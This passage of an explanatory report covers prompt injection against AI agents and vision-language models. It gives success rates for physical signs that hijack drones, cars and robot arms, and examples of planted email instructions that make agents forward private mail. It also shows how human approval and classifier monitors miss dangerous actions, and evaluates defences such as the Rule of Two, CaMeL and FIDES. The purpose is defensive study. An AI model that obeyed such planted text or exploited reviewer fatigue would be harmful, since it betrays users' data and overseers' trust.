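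Stickers on road signs are less effective over a whole drive than on single images, because they have to work repeatedly. The landing sign does not seem to have this weakness. Burbano and colleagues flew a simulated drone towards two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. With no sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. When the debris-covered roof had a sign, the drone went there in 92% of runs, even though its height and viewing angle and the lighting all kept changing.

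The team also used a small robotic car with a second car blocking its way, so the right command was to stop. They printed signs ordering it forward and photographed the scene with the car's camera in different positions and light. GPT-4o gave the wrong command for 87.8% of photographs when the sign was on the other vehicle and 92.5% when it stood nearby, compared with 4.3% without a sign. For InternVL, the figures were 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4% without a sign, so the often-quoted rate of at least 87% applies only to GPT-4o.

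In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but took the sign as evidence that it was safe to go on. Because the model already had the right information and gave it less weight than the sign, a second sensor that detected the same obstacle might not have helped unless it fed a separate system that could brake.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows much less, perhaps only the name of the system or model, and doesn't know what the user will ask. The attacks succeeded 70 to 98% of the time in simulation, across ten models, and more than 80% of the time on a ground vehicle with a camera. Some tasks involved answering questions about a scene, so a successful attack didn't always cause a wrong movement. The attack text can be on a poster or a plastic bag, which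 makes $F$ and $m$ nearly as low as for a web page, although someone still has to put the object in place.

### What it costs to ignore text

The simplest defence is to keep written text from reaching the planner. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested this in August on a robot arm's task of sorting plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. They photographed the worktable with 20 different notes on it and asked three models for a plan, but the arm never carried out the plans. The table shows how often the plan followed the note, out of 1,800 trials per model for each defence.

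| Model | No defence | Instruction to ignore text in the scene | Second check by the same model | All text masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Notes that resembled ordinary labels never worked, while notes that posed as official orders or safety notices worked 57 to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini. In 99.9% of the successful trials, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The models had read the note and followed it, so making them better at reading would not have helped.

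The second check, a version of the comparison with the user's request, gave a fresh call to the same model the photograph, the original command and the proposed plan, and had it judge whether the plan followed the command. About one in seven of the successful attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded, and one in ten of those on Gemini. Most of these used a few kinds of note, mainly those that claimed authority or imitated safety notices. The check isn't independent, because the same model sees the same note again. An attacker who knew which notes got past it would also succeed more often than these averages.

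Masking uses ordinary software to find text in the photograph and paint over it before the picture reaches the model. With masking, none of the 5,400 attacks worked. But a robot that sorts plastic fruit doesn't need to read. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that masking might impair a robot that has to read shelf labels, food packaging or medicine bottles, though they didn't measure this. A car with the same protection couldn't read a "road closed" sign. Li and colleagues propose a more selective filter for smart glasses that hides only text that looks risky, but the filter then has to determine which text is risky.

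Chang, Xue and colleagues point out in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (April 2026) that a sign telling drivers to turn right may guide a car round a roadblock, have nothing to do with its route, or be a trap that sends it off a cliff. The wording is the same in each case, and nothing in the image proves who put the sign up. The researchers therefore tested both whether agents follow helpful text and whether they resist misleading text.

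Their main measurements concern an agent that edits pictures. The helpful text was a notice that the picture was under copyright or should not be changed, and the misleading text asked for a different or harmful edit. Without a defence, an agent based on GPT-4o followed 55.9% of the helpful notices and 7.8% of the misleading ones. A filter that removed all embedded instructions cut both figures to zero. GPT-5 produced similar results without a filter, following none of the misleading text and only 3.7% of the helpful notices. It would have had a perfect score on a test that included only attacks. Qwen3-VL-32B's good result on the sorting task may also come from ignoring embedded text, since its explanation did not mention the note in about four-fifths of the failed attacks.

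Chang and colleagues propose dividing the work among three calls to the model. The first lists all the text and symbols in the image, the second judges whether they are legitimate constraints or attempts to change the task, and the third makes the plan. With GPT-4o, this raised the share of helpful notices the model followed to 99.0% and cut the share of misleading notices it followed to 1.1%. Six of the seven models tested followed at least 90% of the helpful notices, while DeepSeek's model followed only 38%.

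These are good results, but they don't yet show that the method would work in a car. It makes three calls in sequence, and the team acknowledges that the delay could be a problem for driving. The driving tests used edited street photographs, on which an unprotected model obeyed an advertisement and ignored a "road closed" sign, while the protected one got both right. The judging step also reads the attacker's text, so a sign that looked official enough might pass. When the attacker had full access to a model and could make faint changes to the whole image, 34 to 56% of misleading attacks still got through.

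Whether reading is worth the risk depends on how often each kind of text appears. Let $r$ be the rate at which a machine encounters real signs that it needs to read, and $b$ the harm it avoids by obeying one. Let $a$ be the rate of malicious signs, $p$ their chance of success and $d$ the damage from a success. Reading reduces total harm if

$$r\,b > a\,p\,d$$

On public roads, real signs are common and malicious ones are very rare, so a car that ignored all writing would probably be more dangerous than one that could be misled. By contrast, an agent that reads email needs the facts in a message but seldom has to obey a stranger's instructions, so $b$ is small for instructions. Anyone can also send the agent malicious instructions.

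A car can't obey only its owner, because the law requires it to obey strangers too. Burbano and colleagues similarly argue that authentication suits a smart speaker serving one household but not a car that meets an unfamiliar road worker holding a sign. They conclude that the machine has to judge whether an instruction fits its situation, whoever gave it.

### Vehicles on public roads

There is no public report of anyone hijacking a deployed vehicle with a written sign. In February, a source at a self-driving company told Ismail (2026), for *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, that no production car yet relied solely on a vision-language model to control its behaviour.

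However, such models do have some influence on cars that carry passengers. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one, trained using Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, the model can prompt the car to take another route or turn round. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the model provides only "hints", because it is too slow for real-time control and poor at judging space. A separate system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

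If a sign did mislead Waymo's model, this second system should still reject a path into pedestrians. It would be less likely to reject a lawful and safe detour, so a sign might send a car on the wrong route without causing a crash. This is speculation, since Waymo uses more sources of information than the planners in these experiments, including lidar, radar and detailed maps.

Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, told Ismail that such attacks would matter only for a car that relied entirely on one model for sensing and control. Its own system combines several models with fixed safety rules. It also gives less weight to a new sign if other cars have not followed it. This form of redundancy does work for text, because an attacker who puts up a sign doesn't control how other drivers respond to it. But it offers little help to the first cars that pass, and it could make a car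 slow to obey a real sign that road workers put up recently.

Some companies are moving towards fewer separate checks. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" neural networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. The companies say these networks can reason like people. Waymo, a competitor, says it tried purely end-to-end systems and they did not meet its safety standard. It is unclear how these networks respond to written instructions. If they follow them and no other system reviews the result, a misleading sign could affect the steering directly.

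## Limits on permissions and approval by people

None of the defences described so far stops every false signal or planted instruction, so designers can also limit what a deceived agent can do. Most of these limits reduce the damage in Manadhata and colleagues' ratio of damage to effort, but don't make the agent harder to fool.

### Limiting the damage

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies from the other four countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, describes a hypothetical company that ignores this principle. The company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because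 a trusted agent took every step. If the agent had been allowed only to draft purchase orders, the attacker could have created false drafts but not changed contracts or approved payments.

The table shows how the common limits affect the ratio.

| Limit | What it does | Term it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | withholds data and actions the task doesn't need | lowers damage |
| Short-lived credentials | make login keys expire when a job ends | lowers damage over time, and may raise effort |
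| Sandbox | confines the agent's programs to an isolated area | lowers damage |
| Limits on outgoing connections | block traffic to addresses nobody has approved | lowers damage, and removes some exit points |
| Spending cap | limits what the agent can pay out in a period | lowers damage |
| Reversible actions | let someone restore the earlier state | lowers damage, if someone notices in time |
| Approval by a person | makes the attacker get an action past a reviewer | raises effort |

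The 2007 measure does not account for time, so a key that expires in an hour scores the same as a permanent one with the same privilege, though an attacker who steals it can do much less with it. If the agent receives a key only when it needs one, the attacker also has to attack while the key is valid, which takes more effort.

A spending cap is easier to express in numbers. If an agent can spend at most $k$ a day and its owner takes $T$ days to notice a problem, the loss is at most

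$$L_{\max} = k\,T$$

If an agent can spend at most $50 a day and its owner checks the account once a week, an attacker can take at most $350 between checks. Daily limits on emails or deletions also limit the damage, but caps help less when a single action does most of the harm, such as sending one confidential file.

Whether an agent's action can be undone often depends on somebody else's system. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant booking gym classes had removed another customer from a waiting list. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the user had not explicitly approved this and the agent could not undo it. No attacker was involved, but limits on permissions help in such cases too, because they apply whatever causes a harmful action.

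The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI companies, calls limits of this kind deterministic controls. A planted sentence can change what a model tries to do, but it can't open a network connection that the surrounding software blocks. It can, however, get past a filter that looks for suspicious text.

Sandboxes are already common for agents that write software. According to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*, Codex runs by default without network access, in a sandbox that typically confines it to the current project. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

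### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. In his account, the attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them by sending the private data out. Removing any one of the three features prevents the theft.

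Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a means of outside communication, including one that loads an image or gives the user a link to click, because the request can contain data. A designer who removes only an agent's ability to send email may therefore leave it able to send data out in other ways.

The trifecta concerns only the theft of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other harms. Until models can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

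- A: it can process untrusted input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts, for example by deleting a file or making a booking. If a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously, and that at least a person should approve its actions or another reliable check should validate them.

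Willison (2025) welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* but objected that an agent with A and C can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. This reading makes the rule consistent, but it leaves few useful agents with only A and C. Meta also changed its label for the three permitted pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

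### One mailbox agent in four designs

Suppose an agent summarises new mail, searches old mail, writes replies, and files or deletes messages. In Meta's example, a spam email contains instructions for such an agent to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The table applies the Rule of Two to this agent.

| Properties | Restriction | Attack it stops | Task lost | Harm that remains |
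|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | none | none | none | theft, deletion, false replies |
| B and C | reads mail only from trusted senders | instructions from strangers | dealing with new contacts | instructions from a trusted sender's hijacked account; the agent's own mistakes |
| A and C | works in a test environment, without real mail or accounts | theft of private mail, damage to real accounts | nearly all of its work | little, while the isolation holds |
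| A and B | reads everything, but can't send, file or delete | forwarding and deletion | replying and filing without the user | false summaries, misleading drafts |

The design with B and C depends on which sources the filter treats as trusted. If a friend forwards a message from a stranger, the email contains untrusted text even though it comes from a trusted sender. The design also excludes email the user wants from new senders, such as a plumber's first email.

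Giving the agent a separate mailbox for public enquiries would still leave it with all three properties, not just A and C, because that mailbox is a sensitive system by Ayzenberg's definition. The agent could answer strangers without seeing the owner's personal mail, but planted text might still make it delete a customer's order or send a false answer in the company's name.

For personal mail, the most practical choice is probably to let the agent read everything but leave sending to the user. The Rule of Two requires tighter restrictions than avoiding the trifecta does. An agent that can delete messages and add calendar entries but can't communicate externally avoids the trifecta, yet a planted instruction could make it delete an invoice or add a false appointment. Under the Rule of Two, both actions count as changing state, so the designer must also remove those abilities or require approval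 for them. Moving messages to a folder where the user can restore them would reduce the damage but would still change state.

Even then, false information gets through. The user may act on a summary that planted text has distorted, or send a draft containing the wrong bank details. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answers among the less serious outcomes that its rule doesn't prevent, but the outcome could be serious for a user who pays the wrong account.

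An agent may also switch between designs during a session. It could search the web with no access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection when it opens the mailbox. Text from the web is still in its context, but the agent can no longer send out what it reads. Starting a new session removes that text if the agent has no long-term memory. An agent that retrieves notes made from a stranger's email, as in the GhostWriter attack, starts the new session with untrusted input.

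Another option, which the Frontier Model Forum discusses, is to grant each permission only when a task requires it and revoke it immediately afterwards. This would suit someone who occasionally asks for help with a booking, but it works badly for an agent that updates a calendar from the inbox every day. The user would have to renew the same permissions daily or let the software renew them automatically.

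### What a person can catch

Human approval is another layer of defense that can fail. As with a classifier, a reviewer who lets through a share $m$ of harmful actions cuts an attacker's chance of success from $p$ to $p\,m$, where $m$ ranges from 0 for a perfect reviewer to 1 for one who approves everything.

A person approving an AI agent's work typically sees the command the agent wants to run. Whether that command is harmful may depend on files the person hasn't opened or a web page only the agent has read. The agent's explanation may help, but it may also repeat an attacker's false claim, so even an attentive reviewer can rely on the same false information as the agent. For example, a payment request with the right amount and the wrong account number looks routine unless the reviewer checks the number elsewhere.

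Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts (an earlier figure was 93%). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all prompts. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to a question that comes up less often and concerns the whole task.

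An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command, so $m$ was about 0.86. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

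These people were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer protecting a real database. Anthropic also had a reason to publish unflattering figures about manual approval, since it was announcing a replacement. But the fall from 17% to 5% happened in the same test environment, and is what you would expect if approving harmless commands gets people into the habit of approving.

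Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The Decoder, using earlier Anthropic figures, reported that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to step in when something goes wrong instead of approving actions in advance, which works for a bad edit but is too late for an email that has already been sent.

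### Automated checks in place of prompts

Auto mode, which Anthropic also used as a safeguard in its browser tests, replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier's decisions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. An agent that has accepted a false claim therefore can't use that claim to argue for approval, as it could with a person who reads its explanation.

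The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length about whatever it flagged. In an early version, the quick stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but the share of real dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, which were not necessarily attacks. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

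In the experiment with paid testers, a later version of auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only six, or 5%, of the 116 that auto mode missed, so 110 got past both. Because people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, having both review every command would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%.

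Anthropic's data on actual use show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and they may choose manual approval for riskier work. The figures also don't show how often sessions in each mode were flagged.

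The results for planted instructions provide little evidence about the protection auto mode itself adds. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, made 720 attempts against each of three recent Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with the permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average, or about two of 2,160, so the models resisted nearly all of the attacks by themselves. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model.

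*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent, a separate agent that approves or denies actions that cross the boundary of Codex's sandbox. It approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, a higher share than Claude Code's users do, which is another reason not to judge a reviewer by its approval rate. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with this review. The review therefore stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, though OpenAI released a newer version soon after the test. OpenAI still asks the user, not the reviewing agent, to approve which applications Codex may operate on the user's computer.

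In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent tests of its resistance to planted instructions. He remains more interested in running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

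### Does removing approval widen the attack surface?

If a designer removes approval and changes nothing else, the agent has the same entry points, channels and stored data, so its attack surface stays the same size on a plain count. The weighted measure could increase, however. Its effort term covers the access rights an attacker must acquire, and one can reasonably treat permission for a particular action as such a right. On that reading, removing the reviewer lowers the effort and widens the surface. The flaw in Claude for Chrome supports this view, since its severity rating was higher when the user had let Claude act without approval.

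The effect of removing approval depends on how good the reviewer was. With reviewers like Anthropic's paid testers, it would raise an attacker's chance of success from $0.864\,p$ to $p$, an increase of about 16%. A careful person who reviews three payments a week might catch most false ones, so removing that person would matter far more.

Replacing human approval with an automated check, unlike removing it, could lower an attacker's chance of success. If the check missed 11% of harmful actions, as in the same experiment, that chance would fall from $0.864\,p$ to $0.110\,p$. Agents that don't stop for approval also do more work, which gives attackers more opportunities. Anthropic reports that at companies that have adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25% more code changes. But on the experiment's figures, dangerous actions would have to increase nearly eightfold to cancel the benefit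 of the better check.

This calculation favours the classifier in one respect, because the dangerous commands in the experiment were not tailored to deceive it. A real attacker can practise against a widely sold product, and an attack that passes its classifier once may pass it for every customer. Human reviewers vary more, so an alert one may report an attack that many others approved. Replacing human approval with a good automated check probably reduces exposure when agents do routine work under constant approval prompts. It is still worth having a person review rare actions with large consequences, if that person has the time and an independent source to check against.

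### Official and industry guidance

CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced the Five Eyes guidance on May 1. The agencies write that "every individual component in an agentic AI system widens the attack surface". This is nearly true if the surface is a plain count, but a component that blocks outgoing connections or stores logs where the agent can't alter them may shrink the weighted surface.

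The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise more caution than companies do when they market agents. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They recommend credentials that expire when the task ends, isolation between agents, rate limits, and a way to restore an earlier state. They also advise organisations to expand an agent's access and independence gradually, and to reduce them after failures. Eliminating a repetitive task may sometimes be less risky than giving it to an agent.

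The agencies want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. Their examples of such actions are system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of important records. In one of their scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to "clean up" the firewall logs as well, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. Under the guidance, a person would review such a request before the agent could act on it, and the agent would also have no write access to the logs. The lack of write access would prevent the deletion even if the reviewer approved the request by mistake.

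Requiring a person to approve all outgoing traffic would be impractical for an agent that browses the web, because it sends traffic every time it opens a page. The agencies suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which should let the agent open ordinary pages without asking but make it wait for a person's approval before transferring customer records. They also suggest having several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person's approval when the stakes are high. However, if those agents use the same model, they may make the same mistakes.

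The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but gives more attention to the reviewer's limits. Its brief warns that prompts that users passively click through may create an "illusion of oversight", and says the effect of fatigue is an open research question. The Forum expects that people may come to supervise whole workflows, stepping in for consequential or uncertain actions while routine steps run automatically.

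Guidance and products are diverging on whether people should approve an agent's actions in everyday tasks. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate advised individuals to have a person review and approve their agents' actions, particularly when those actions might affect other people. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

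## Keeping untrusted data away from the agent's decisions

Classifiers and human reviewers let some attacks through, and limiting an agent's permissions removes useful abilities. Another group of designs lets the agent keep its tools but splits it into two models, and only the one without tools reads untrusted text, such as a stranger's email. An instruction planted in the email can still mislead that model, but the model can't carry it out.

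### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant into two language models and a piece of ordinary software. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The software, which he called the controller, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of her latest email, they work as follows:

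1. The privileged model asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as VAR1, and tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model, the only one that can order a deletion, handles the email without reading it. Text planted in the email can therefore make the summary false, but it can't make the assistant delete anything. Willison allowed the privileged model to see the quarantined model's output in one case. If the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories, the controller can check that its answer is one of them and then pass it on.

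He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The design also treats everything the user types as trusted, including text she has copied from somewhere else. A misleading summary could still persuade her to paste private data into a website.

### Patterns with less and more freedom

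In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) catalogued six designs that follow the rule that untrusted input must be unable to trigger any consequential action once an agent has taken it in. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each design gives up some generality. The table lists five of the designs, roughly from least to most freedom for the agent.

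| Pattern | What the agent does | Example | What untrusted text can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | a shop's chatbot links a customer to her last order | nothing the agent does |
| Plan-then-execute | commits to a list of actions before reading any data | send today's calendar to the boss | the content of the message |
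| Map-reduce | has a separate model check each document and return, say, yes or no | send this month's invoices to the accounts department | whether its own document counts as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | plans with placeholders for text it never reads | find an address in a text and write to it | the values behind the placeholders |
| Code-then-execute | writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | reformat the calendar, then send it | the values the program handles |

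The sixth pattern, context minimisation, guards against malicious instructions from the user. For example, a car dealer's chatbot turns a customer's question into a database query, then removes the question from its context before writing the answer, so instructions in the question can't make it offer a discount.

A fixed plan can still cause harm if the actions in it can be misused. In one of the case studies, an assistant that tidies files commits to two harmless-looking commands, one to find files and one to move them. Planted text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. In another, an agent queries databases without seeing the results, so it can't judge whether they answer the user's question.

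### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known code-then-execute system. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it also fixes a flaw in his two-model design. The flaw appears when a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address and the document's name are both in a file of meeting notes that other people can edit.

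First, the privileged model turns the request into a program in a restricted version of Python. It sees the request but not the notes. The program might look like this:

```
notes    = find_file("notes from last meeting")
name     = extract("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = extract("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
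```

Next, ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program line by line. At each "extract" line, it calls the quarantined model, which reads the notes and returns a value in the required format, such as an email address.

The interpreter also labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. The name and address both come from the notes, so they inherit the notes' label.

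Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. The policy might always allow the program to read a file but let it send email only to a recipient the user trusts. For any other recipient, the system can ask the user for approval.

The program alone provides what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity. An agent has this property if it can follow only a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which of the plan's branches the agent takes, but it can't add a new one.

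Control-flow integrity doesn't protect the address. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find it, and if somebody has put a different address there, the program still runs as written but sends the document to the wrong person. The table shows four ways of tampering with the notes. The last column assumes two policies, one requiring that the recipient be trusted and the other that the recipient be allowed to read the document.

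| Change to the notes | Result with the two models alone | Result with both policies |
|---|---|---|
| An added instruction to forward the user's mail | no mail forwarded, since the program has no such step | the same |
| The attacker's address in place of Bob's | the attacker gets the document | the system blocks the email or asks the user |
| A salary list named in place of the document | Bob gets the salary list | the system blocks the email if Bob may not read the list |
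| An outdated contract named, which Bob may read | Bob gets the wrong contract | the same |

The policies check where a value came from, not whether it is true. If Bob isn't a known contact, his real address fails just as a false one would, because both carry the same label. To tell them apart, the system needs another source, such as an address book that outsiders can't edit or the user's confirmation.

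Willison likes that CaMeL doesn't rely on more AI to catch attacks. He considers a detector that stops 99% of them a failure, because attackers will look for the other 1%. The design also helps with privacy. Writing the program takes a capable model, but a smaller one can extract values, perhaps on the user's own device, so the company that runs the larger model never has to receive the user's files.

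### FIDES and answers of limited size

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system from Microsoft. Its planner, the part of the agent that chooses actions, decides one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent. The planner sees trusted results directly. When a tool returns something less trusted than what the planner has read so far, FIDES stores it and gives the planner a placeholder instead.

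Information-flow control means labelling data by origin and sensitivity and enforcing rules on what each label may influence. In FIDES, a text made from two sources $x$ and $y$ gets a label that combines theirs:

$$\text{readers}(xy) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y), \qquad \text{writers}(xy) = \text{writers}(x) \cup \text{writers}(y)$$

If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may receive a summary of both. But anyone who could write to either document may have influenced that summary.

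Two basic policies use these labels. The first permits a consequential action only if the decision to take it and all its details come from trusted sources. The second permits data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Designers can relax the first policy, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in its body.

Sometimes the planner has to know something about the text hidden from it. Suppose a user asks the agent to check her last three emails for a meeting request and create the event if there is one. The planner can ask a quarantined model whether there is a request and restrict the answer to yes or no, so the emails can convey only one bit to the planner. A second call extracts the date and the participants and puts them in the calendar without showing them to the planner. A stranger could therefore cause a false appointment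 but couldn't get the planner to forward mail.

Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their main tests because few of the benchmark's tasks needed them, so the results don't show how well such answers work.

### What protection costs on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office suite, a travel agency, a bank and the messaging service Slack. Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. The last column is a simple average of the four settings.

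| Agent | Policy checks | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary | on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES | off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES | on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Under attack, the ordinary agent without checks carried out 152 planted tasks, excluding cases the benchmark scored incorrectly. FIDES without checks carried out 21, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a placeholder and reading its contents. With the checks on, neither agent carried out any.

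The paper stresses that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. Someone who now uses an unprotected agent would be more interested in the fall in task completion from 84.3% to 50.0%. A better model narrows the gap. With o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES led the ordinary agent by 16 points when both had checks on and trailed it by only 6.3 points with checks off. Both models are old, so current ones would probably do better, but they wouldn't help with tasks the policy is meant to block.

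Later tests found that CaMeL reduced task completion even more. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *Kairos* (2026) reports that CaMeL with its policies on cut the attack success rate from 28.3% to 0.4%, and task completion from 87.0% to 40.4%. Both papers present competing systems, so the researchers had little reason to get the best out of CaMeL. Even so, their results agree in direction with *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which also presents an alternative and found that switching on the policy checks halved CaMeL's completion of the banking tasks. CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. These results support that claim for blocking attacks but not for completing tasks.

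AgentDojo may also be too easy. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on AgentDojo and on a new set of less predictable tasks. With most of the defences, agents still completed more than half of the AgentDojo tasks under attack, but on the new set GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with any of the defences built on it than with no defence.

### Chrome checks the planner from outside

These designs are hard to use in a web browser, because an agent often can't tell what to click until it has seen the page. In Chrome, Google lets the planner read the page. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, acknowledges that this makes the planner "inherently vulnerable" to planted instructions. Google therefore put several checks between the planner's decision and the browser.

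Google's User Alignment Critic is a separate model based partly on the two-model design and CaMeL. It receives a description of each proposed action but no unfiltered web content, and it vetoes any action that doesn't serve the user's goal. After a veto, the planner can try another plan or hand control back to the user.

Another check limits which sites the agent can use. If the agent is collecting ingredients from a recipe site and filling a basket at a supermarket, it doesn't need to open the user's bank site. The design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type, though the first version had only the second. A gating function that isn't exposed to web content controls what goes on the lists. Chrome also prompts the user before the agent visits a bank site, signs in with a saved password or completes a purchase.

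This is weaker than control-flow integrity because no trusted program fixes the actions in advance. Protection against a hijacked planner therefore depends on the critic, itself a language model, detecting that something is wrong. Google Cloud says the critic vetoes a hijacked action instantly, but Parker gives no figures for how often it does so or how many tasks the checks interrupt.

Limiting an agent to approved sites also doesn't stop attacks within those sites. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of 19 attacks from the WASP benchmark that make an agent send an unauthorised web request. Restricting the agent to approved sites stopped the five attacks that involved another site but none of the 14 that stayed on the same one. In one of those 14, the user wanted to comment on a software project, and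 the attack tried to add an access key on the same website. When the researchers also listed which operations the task needed, all 19 attacks failed. Chrome's critic might catch such an action too, but the test didn't include it.

### Screen agents that plan blind

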